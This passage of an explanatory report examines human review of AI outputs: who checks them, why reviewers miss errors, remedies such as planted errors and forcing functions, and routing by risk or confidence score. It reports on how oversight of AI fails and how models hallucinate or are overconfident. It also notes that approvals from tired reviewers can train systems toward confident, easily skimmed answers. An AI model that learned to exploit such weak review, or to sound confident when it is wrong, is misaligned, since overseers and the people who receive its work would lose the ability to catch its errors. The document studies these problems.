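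Trattner offers a second possible reason why checking took little effort. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told him that "hallucinations are surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Summarising one finished article is a much narrower task, so it may produce fewer errors. Trattner cannot separate this effect from that of the reporter's knowledge. A newsroom could do so by giving the same summaries to colleagues who had not worked on the stories, then comparing how long each group took and what share of the errors it caught.

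Closeness also has a weakness. A reporter who knows that the mayor resigned on Tuesday may not notice that the summary leaves the date unclear, because the reporter fills it in from memory. An editor who comes to the text fresh is in the reader's position, and is more likely to stumble over the gap. The editor is less likely to know that the resignation was really on Wednesday. The two checks therefore overlap less than they seem to, and the editor's extra minute may be worth paying for even when the reporter is careful. (At VG, Schibsted's largest newspaper, a second AI model screens some outputs before either of them looks.)

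### Reviewers who start cold

Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* describes a new division of labour in offices. "Content creators" who are good at prompting produce proposals, reports and presentations, even in fields where they have no expertise. They send these to "content reviewers", the experts, who must correct the errors, improve the text and take responsibility for it. A creator can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours reading and rewriting it.

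According to Tate and Yang, the creator used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer 20%, but now the creator does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. The reviewer's share can grow even if the reviewer does no extra work. Suppose a report once took the creator 16 hours and the reviewer four. If the creator now spends half an hour and the reviewer still spends four hours, the reviewer's share rises to 89%, and the organisation saves 15.5 hours.

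But the reviewer's four hours may no longer be enough. A colleague who had spent 16 hours on a report could answer questions about it and had probably caught many of its mistakes. A creator who doesn't know the field can't answer those questions or catch those mistakes. The expert then has to find out where each claim came from as well as whether it is right, so some of the creator's former work moves to a more expensive person. The creator's team will record a saving, and the added cost will appear only in the expert's timesheet, if it is recorded at all.

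Tate and Yang wrote the article after New Zealand's government proposed using AI to make up for a much smaller public service. Their evidence comes from a panel of industry speakers and from organisations they talked to, so it does not show what has happened to public servants. But a ministry that cut its policy staff and kept a few experts to approve AI drafts would recreate the same arrangement. The experts would have the authority to reject a draft but few colleagues left to write a better one.

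Expertise in a field is easy to confuse with knowledge of a particular case. Specialists can use their expertise to spot claims that are implausible in general, but they need to know the case to spot a plausible claim that is false. For example, any qualified doctor reading an AI-drafted note of a medical consultation would question a dose ten times too high. But if the note says the patient has stopped taking a blood thinner when the patient has just started, the doctor who was in the room can correct it at once, while an equally qualified colleague might find it reasonable, because patients do stop taking blood thinners.

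A specialist can refuse to sign, which in law and medicine often prevents the organisation from going ahead. But specialists' time is expensive. If a lawyer bills by the hour, the client may pay for the check, and may reasonably ask why an AI-drafted contract costs nearly as much as one drafted without AI.

Some organisations will find it simpler to set up a dedicated review team. Checking the insurer's 10,000 letters a month, at four minutes each, would take four or five full-time staff. They would soon learn to spot recurring faults, such as the system misreading water damage exclusions. They would also have no claims of their own to fall behind on when they rejected a letter. But because they would not have spoken to the customers or assessed the damage, they would have to read the file every time, while a claims handler who had worked on the case would need to read only the letter.

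Former employees can bring some of this knowledge back. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the reviewer is usually someone the company already had. Some are senior people it let go and then rehired as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune complains that the company pays twice for the same expertise. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't count such cases, though it cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers they replaced with AI. A higher rate may still be worth paying, because an expert who charges twice as much but checks an output in a quarter of the time costs half as much per output.

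### Contractors who grade the answers

Contractors who rate chatbot answers are among the reviewers furthest removed from the original work. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Among other things, they check whether a reply flatters the user or presents ChatGPT as a person. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

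The contractors can see the conversation, sometimes including private details that OpenAI's filters have missed, but not the username. If someone asks for advice about a dispute with a landlord, the contractor cannot ask what the lease says or find out later whether the advice worked. A low score cannot help that user, who already has the reply. OpenAI or its suppliers pay the contractors for their time, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) gives reported rates of more than $50 an hour on some assignments.

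Some of these reviewers have used AI to do their job. Three contractors on OpenAI projects described their work to Cox (2026) for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two of them said that people had lost work for using AI. One called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, an agency that supplied two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

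A second layer of reviewers looks for contractors who use AI to do their work. Under internal instructions, these reviewers check the overall pattern of a contractor's work for signs such as repetitive words, too many dashes and very fast completion. They may not use AI detectors, described in the instructions as unreliable, or any other AI tools, including Grammarly. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. A company that wants human judgement of its AI system's answers therefore also has to pay someone to check that the judgement came from a human.

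Bergens Tidende can accept fast checks that would look like misconduct on Project Lily. A reporter who approves a summary in ten seconds may already know the story. A contractor has never seen the conversation before, so one who finishes a long conversation that quickly has probably not read it.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. This reviewer had enough time and information but did not want to make the models better. Accounts from four anonymous workers cannot show how common these practices are. One document mentioned projects with more than 10,000 contractors, most of whom may be doing careful work. But the case shows that pay and a ban are not always enough when reviewers have no stake in the output and nobody can easily tell careful scores from careless ones.

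Good qualifications don't solve this problem if the job doesn't use them. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Osborne, a journalist who labels AI-generated videos and prompts by whether they meet quality standards. He values the steady income but feels he is "not using journalism skills at all". At a newspaper, he could have been checking summaries of his own stories.

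### When the recipient finds the fault

If nobody else checks an AI output properly, whoever receives it has to. In August 2026, the New York Times was testing AI summaries in its website search with a small group of users. This was the newsroom's first test of AI-generated text that no journalist or editor had checked before publication, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026). The newspaper's union wants its contract to require human control.

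The search results link to the original articles, so a reader could check the summary against them. But people use a summary to avoid reading the articles, and few would suspect a fault in one that read well. A reader who did find a fault could report it but couldn't correct it for other readers. The newspaper saves the minute an editor would spend checking the summary, while each reader who wants to be sure of it has to spend several minutes doing so.

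Opposing lawyers are unusually good at finding faults in what they receive because they know the law, have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and are paid to read closely. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York attorney whose court filings contained false AI-generated citations. After imposing sanctions that ended the case, a federal judge ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The judge noted that the attorney had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

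Repayment on this scale is rare. The insurer's customer with the burst pipe knows what happened and may have a copy of the policy, but probably doesn't know how to read an exclusion clause. If the customer spent an afternoon on the phone to the insurer, that time would never appear in the insurer's accounts. An organisation that counts only its own staff's hours can therefore make its oversight look cheaper by moving the checking to its customers.

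### The last person to sign

Tate and Yang give accountability as the main reason for keeping a person in the loop. An AI tool cannot hold rights or owe duties, so a person or an organisation must answer for what it produces. In practice, whoever approved the output last often gets the blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person working with a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened. But this protects the system and the organisations behind it, at the person's expense. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the aircraft by hand.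 Much of the discussion afterwards centred on the pilots' mistakes.

The claims handler with 40 seconds and no file is in a moral crumple zone, and so, to some extent, was the Detroit detective who took the blame for a false facial recognition match. But some reviewers are blamed for failing at a job they could have done. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a brief contained legal authorities that AI had invented. A federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had violated the rules of professional conduct. A lawyer with access to a legal database can usually find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, and has the power to delete it if it doesn't.

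The third attorney was the local counsel, a lawyer who handles filings in a particular court for colleagues based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had broken the rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two attorneys.

That seems a sensible way to divide the blame. The people who had the best chance to catch the error were penalised, and the late arrival of the brief reduced the penalty but didn't remove the responsibility that came with signing. A reviewer in that position now has a good reason to ask for the draft a day earlier, or to refuse to file it unread. Refusing could mean missing a court deadline, though, and a junior employee who holds up a manager's report takes a similar risk. An organisation that wants its last signatory to check documents has to accept that some will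 be late, and the claims handler's employer has to accept fewer than 90 letters an hour.

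## How reviewers catch errors and why they miss them

A reviewer can have the source document, enough time and full authority to reject an output, and still miss its errors. Psychologists have long studied this kind of failure in people who search X-ray images and luggage for rare targets. They treat the search as a detection task with a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, an approach that also suits the review of AI output.

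Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty. A reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 4% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sends back | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| Reviewer approves | 15 | 912 | 927 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer lets 15 faults through and rejects 38 good outputs, so more than half of the rejections are mistakes. Still, only 1.6% of approved outputs are faulty, compared with 5% before review.

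Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. The reviewer makes the right decision on 947 of the 1,000 outputs, or 94.7%, but someone who approved everything unread would be right 95% of the time and catch no errors.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use a standard theory of detection that separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from everything else, or here, faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence a person requires before calling something a target. Reviewers who lower their criterion catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. In the simplest version of the model, the reviewer above could catch 90% of the faults with no gain in sensitivity, but would then send back about 152 sound outputs instead of 38. Catching more faults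 without rejecting more sound outputs requires greater sensitivity, which might come from better sources, more knowledge or more time.

Employers can unintentionally change how readily reviewers object. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which participants had to judge correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand, imitating errors that language models make with such tables. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The extra step made them more reluctant to object, and requiring a written report for each override might do the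 same.

### How many faults people catch

How often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors they had to apply the reporting rules to see, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

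More effort might not have helped much. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference, though the bonus may have been too small at £0.75 for the top 10%. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI, and were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms.

Doctors did worse than this with AI-drafted messages to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained serious faults:

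- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each fault, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only five doctors flagged the reply about a child, and one doctor corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

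Twenty doctors and four faults are too few for a precise estimate, and a doctor may be more careful with a real patient. But these reviewers had the expertise and the authority to rewrite every draft. The reply about the child was dangerous mainly because of what it left out. General advice about stomach viruses can be sound, so to notice the omission a doctor had to go back to the parent's message and consider what else the symptoms could mean.

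### Rare faults and wandering attention

More than a fifth of the drafts in that simulation were faulty. A good system makes fewer errors than that, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

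When almost every image is clean, people miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Caruso and colleagues attribute this mainly to people wanting stronger evidence before they report a target. People may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

If only five of 1,000 AI outputs are faulty, and a reviewer still catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 4% of sound ones, about 40 of every 43 rejections will be mistakes. A reviewer who keeps hearing that the rejected outputs were fine could easily become hesitant to reject anything. Several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss suggest that such feedback does harm. People who were told after each image whether they had been right became more reluctant to report rare targets, apparently because a long run of correct "nothing there" answers had led them to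 expect no target.

A better AI system can send fewer faulty outputs to customers even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an improved system produces ten faulty outputs per 1,000 instead of 50, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 50%. Five faulty outputs now reach customers instead of 15. But the reviewer still reads 1,000 outputs and catches only five faults instead of 35, so each catch takes seven times as much reading.

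Most of this research uses letters, luggage and medical scans. Someone checking a report has to understand it as well as search it, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for text.

Attention may matter as much as the criterion. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that when targets are rare, people's minds wander more often, and they miss targets that appear while they are distracted. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors they studied became less vigilant in a similar way because most of the drafts were fine.

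It is less clear how quickly attention declines over a working day. In the emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they may have sped up because they were learning the task. The sessions in these studies were also short, at ten tables or 18 messages. The claims handler who reads 600 letters in a shift may be far less attentive by the last hour than anyone in these studies. The insurer could measure this by planting similar faults in morning and late-afternoon letters and comparing the catch rates.

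### The pull of the machine's answer

Boredom affects any inspector, but a reviewer of AI output also sees the machine's answer, which can lead to automation bias. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, has a similar effect even when the answer doesn't come from a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

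AI suggestions can strongly influence a reviewer's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

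*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of whether physicians notice when an AI system breaks down. In the trial, 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had achieved 96% accuracy in validation, then lowered its reliability in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The rest answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

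The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of its errors there. The clearest evidence of the AI's influence comes from the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but once the AI got worse, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

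Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians reported that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own judgement dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

Two features of the trial limit how far its results apply to generated text. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an additional warning sign, which may have confused participants. More importantly, the AI was a classifier that gave one of two answers. The physicians could check its answer only by listening again, whereas a claims handler who doubts a refusal letter can look up the clause in the policy.

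### Forming a view first

To reduce anchoring, reviewers can be asked to give their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can proceed. It did not improve physicians' performance overall in a study by Schlicker and colleagues, who had expected it to help. In the last block, physicians who answered first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

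Forcing functions have worked better elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in experiments with single, self-contained decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three different forcing methods failed, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and who may most need help.

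An experiment on AI-written assessments had more encouraging results. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points off on a five-point scale, and warned participants only that the assistant could be wrong. Participants also rated how far they agreed with the AI. Those ratings would correctly rank a randomly chosen planted error below a randomly chosen sound score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' own scores also became more accurate with the AI's help.

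These reviewers had already watched and scored each video, which may be why they could challenge the AI. But everyone scored first, so the experiment can't show how much that step contributed. Dong and colleagues also left out errors that people could not verify from the video, which made the task easier than many real reviews.

People who rely less on AI seem to begin by understanding the task. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who used a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most tended to skip the initial reading and paste in whole paragraphs, and they accepted false claims even when they had hesitated over them. The others read the task carefully and worked through the material in more detail. But careful people may be more likely both to read first and to rely less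 on AI, so making a careless person read first might not reduce their reliance.

Reviewers who form a complete view before reading generated text might have to write the whole document themselves, which would cancel the time saved. A quicker method is to question how the AI approached the task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some considered how changing a step would alter the result, some did both, and a control group did neither.

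Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so an employer who asked staff which to use would probably have picked the weaker one. Ghosh and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier research, where people found the most effective forcing functions frustrating.

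The housing manager could use a light version of this method. Before opening the AI's summary, they could take a minute to list what any building survey should cover, such as structure, roof, heating, electrics and immediate dangers. A summary with no mention of heating or electrics would then look incomplete. The list wouldn't expose the invented repair cost, but it would give the manager a reason to look for the locked plant room.

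### Explanations and highlighted uncertainty

Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive to reviewers. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations generally increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources that people could verify, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong answers.

The difference may lie in how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. In the burst-pipe case, a paragraph about why insurers exclude water damage would only make the wrongful refusal more convincing. If the screen showed the exclusion clause next to the letter, the claims handler could see in seconds that the exclusion applied only to slow leaks.

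Some tools instead mark the most uncertain parts of an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people outside the medical professions. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions while seeing a language model's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty and accepted about half of the wrong answers. The other groups saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, separate scores for the steps of its reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

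No display significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for reasoning steps made people check less. People who saw the scores opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without scores. The detailed display apparently made them feel they had already examined the answer.

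Villavicencio and colleagues attribute the results partly to the difficulty of the questions and partly to the scores, since language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The shading also reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, and a false statement can consist entirely of probable words. More accurate scores might help, and *PaperTrail* mentions a laboratory study in which highlighting helped users catch errors. However, highlighting cannot show users what the AI left out.

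### Planting errors

If reviewers miss errors because they rarely see any, an employer can add some to the work they review. Airports already do this with software that inserts fake weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners who spot one that it was a test. Screeners who fall below the required standard must take more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a T among similar Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In some sessions, they added displays with known answers and afterwards circled any T in red. The students then found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students had become better at spotting the target, not just more willing to report one.

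That success is notable because many other methods have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including eye-tracking feedback on the areas a person hasn't searched, splitting the display in half, and making people wait before they answer. Studies have found mixed results on whether having two people do the same search helps. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the problem, but this method makes them pick an item even when no target is present. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item was really a target, people began missing rare targets again.

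Planted targets have a serious limit. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that the students tended to look at items resembling the frequently planted letter, but inspected no more items than before. Similarly, if an insurer planted only invented sums of money, its handlers might become very good at finding invented sums and no better at noticing a missing deadline. The insurer would have to plant omissions and misread clauses too, and update the mix as the AI's real errors changed. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw every letter containing a planted error before it reached a customer.

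Even if planted errors don't improve detection, they are still useful for measuring it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers offer reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Reviewers who feared for their jobs might start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise both the measured catch rate and the number of false alarms.

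### Whether oversight erodes the overseer

All of these remedies depend on reviewers who know the work well enough to recognise a fault. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this knowledge. Designers automate most of a job and leave an operator to monitor the system and handle whatever it cannot. The operator stops practising the skills and loses touch with the details of the process, but must still take over when something goes wrong, often in the hardest cases. Operators of highly automated systems may therefore need more training than their predecessors.

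A claims handler who wrote every letter would look up the water damage exclusion several times a week. After two years of approving drafts instead, the same handler may only half remember it, and a newcomer who has never written a refusal may not know that the difference between a burst pipe and a slow leak matters.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that people who rely on AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build knowledge, all of which they need to judge its work. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

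Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed answers over correct ones, and those answers are even harder to review. The industrial plant operators Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" did not face this danger.

The evidence for lasting skill loss varies in quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that report fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among long-term users of AI or other automation. They also cite programmers who say they feel distant from the code they review, and early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such reports make the concern plausible, but neither a feeling of distance nor a brain measurement during one task shows that a reviewer catches fewer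 errors than before.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, and that people will adapt to AI just as they learned how much to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a long series of actions that a person is supposed to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. The first reply is much stronger for agents than for letters and summaries, which a reviewer can still take time to read and compare with a source.

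The heart-sound trial is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Among the physicians who answered first, unassisted accuracy did not decline over the 40 recordings, but confidence did. A single session is far too short to reveal the slow loss that Bainbridge described. It does show that people can lose confidence in their judgement without their judgement getting worse, which an employer could easily mistake for lost skill. The remedies differ, since a reviewer who has forgotten the policy needs to study it, while one who wrongly defers to the AI may need to see their own record of correct answers.

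Regular practice without AI could help with both problems, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. Schlicker and colleagues think that having physicians judge first may preserve their skills even if it doesn't improve their immediate decisions, though it takes longer. Suppose the insurer's handlers wrote 500 of their 10,000 monthly letters without AI. Each would take 15 minutes, compared with four minutes to check an AI draft, so the practice would add about 92 hours of work a month. The insurer could randomly assign half its handlers to do this and compare the two groups' catch rates after a year.

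## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

Reviewers can catch faults only in the outputs they see. An organisation that can't afford to have people check every output needs routing, meaning rules or models that decide which outputs go to a person. There are four basic routing methods, which an organisation can combine.

| Method | What goes in | What reaches the person | Faults that slip past |
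|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every output | Every output | Those the reviewer misses |
| Review by category of risk | The output's type, subject or audience | Everything in the risky categories | Faults in the "safe" categories, and risky outputs filed in the wrong one |
| Review triggered by low confidence | A score for each output | Outputs that score below a threshold | Confident mistakes |
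| Random sampling | Every output, with an equal chance of selection | A small share | Nearly every fault outside the sample |

### When a check pays for itself

As a basic rule, an output is worth reviewing when the chance of a fault, times the catch rate, times the harm a fault does, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose 2% of an insurer's letters contain a fault, reviewers catch 70% of the faults, and each fault that gets through does $200 of harm. Checking a letter then avoids 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80 of harm on average. If the check costs $4, the insurer loses an average of $1.20 per letter. If each fault does $2,000 of harm, the same check avoids $28 on average and is worth making.

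The insurer can also work out a break-even point. If a fault would cause $200 of harm, a $4 check pays for itself only when the chance of a fault is above about 2.9%. If the harm would be $2,000, the break-even point falls to 0.29%. So the insurer doesn't need a precise estimate for each letter, as long as it knows whether the chance of a fault is above or below the break-even point.

Two of these numbers are easy to underestimate. The harm should include both what the customer loses and what the insurer later spends on the complaint. The cost of a check should include false alarms. If reviewers wrongly reject 4% of sound letters and each rejection wastes $10 of work, that adds about 39 cents to the average cost of a check.

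Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use a similar rule to rank outputs when reviewers have time for only some of them. They calculate an answer's review value by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by its impact and by how readily someone could correct it, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But about 102 of the answers selected by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

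No human reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues decided how serious and how correctable each kind of error was. Their ranking favours errors that are easy to correct. It put nearly every wrong number in the queue but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. When they weighted errors by severity, it left more harm unreviewed than ranking by risk alone did. The scoring didn't count any benefit from rejecting an answer without correcting it. A claims handler who can't work out what a refusal letter should say can still stop it, so the insurer should care more about whether reviewers will notice a fault than about how easily they can fix it.

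### Full review and review by category

The Norwegian newspaper VG uses full review for Buddy Reader, an AI tool that comments on articles and explains difficult words. In an account published by OpenAI, VG says a journalist checks every suggestion before anyone uses it. Full review is practical when each check is quick. Bergens Tidende reporters, for example, need at most a couple of minutes to check a summary of their own story. Checking all 10,000 of the insurer's monthly letters at $4 each would cost $40,000, and reviewers would still miss 60 of the 200 faulty ones.

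Reviewing by category can save much of that money. Suppose 1,500 of the letters are claim refusals, and a fault does $2,000 of harm in a refusal but $200 in any other letter. The fault rate is 2% in both groups. Checking only the refusals costs $6,000, catches 21 of their 30 faults and avoids $42,000 of harm. Checking the other 8,500 letters would cost $34,000 and avoid only $23,800 of harm, so the insurer would do better not to check them, even though about 170 will go out with faults.

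Categories are easy to explain to staff and inspectors, and they don't rely on the AI system to rate its own work. But somebody has to decide in advance which letters are risky. Even a seemingly harmless letter acknowledging a claim could cause the customer to lose the whole claim if it gives the wrong deadline for sending evidence. If software sorts the letters, it might label one that pays half a claim and refuses the rest as "payments", and no one would read it. The law can also override calculations about which letters are worth reviewing, since the ICO's draft guidance expects a person to review each significant decision that an organisation describes as having meaningful human involvement.

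### Routing by confidence

A confidence gate gives each output a score, releases those above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Its reliability depends on how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. The simplest way to get a score is to prompt the model for a confidence rating. Another method uses the probabilities the model assigned to each word or part of a word when generating the output. A third trains a separate scorer on earlier outputs that people or software have marked right or wrong.

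*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared these methods on a small language model that answered about 81% of its questions correctly. The model's stated confidence was close to useless for separating correct answers from wrong ones. It took only eight values across 10,705 answers, and with the threshold at 50%, the gate released almost everything. A scorer trained on the model's internal state did much better. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers the gate released were correct, and it released 76% of all the correct answers.

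At those rates, about 190 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. The gate would release about 650 answers without review, including about 30 confident mistakes. Reviewers would receive the other 350, about 160 of them wrong. They would read about a third as much as if they reviewed everything, and they would see faults far more often, which might keep them more alert than a queue of nearly perfect outputs would.

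A well-calibrated score is not necessarily useful for routing. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual accuracy, so about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to check. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the model's stated confidence was among the best-calibrated scores but was the worst at picking out errors. Their trained scorer worked less well on kinds of questions it had not seen in training. They tested only one small model, almost entirely on questions whose answers appeared in a given passage.

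Larger models often do better, though not reliably. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34% confident but right less than 10% of the time. An insurer that set its confidence threshold using simple letters would therefore release too many difficult ones without review.

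ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some that almost nobody could answer without looking, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Guessing at random and admitting it scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five of the 15 models did worse than an honest guesser.

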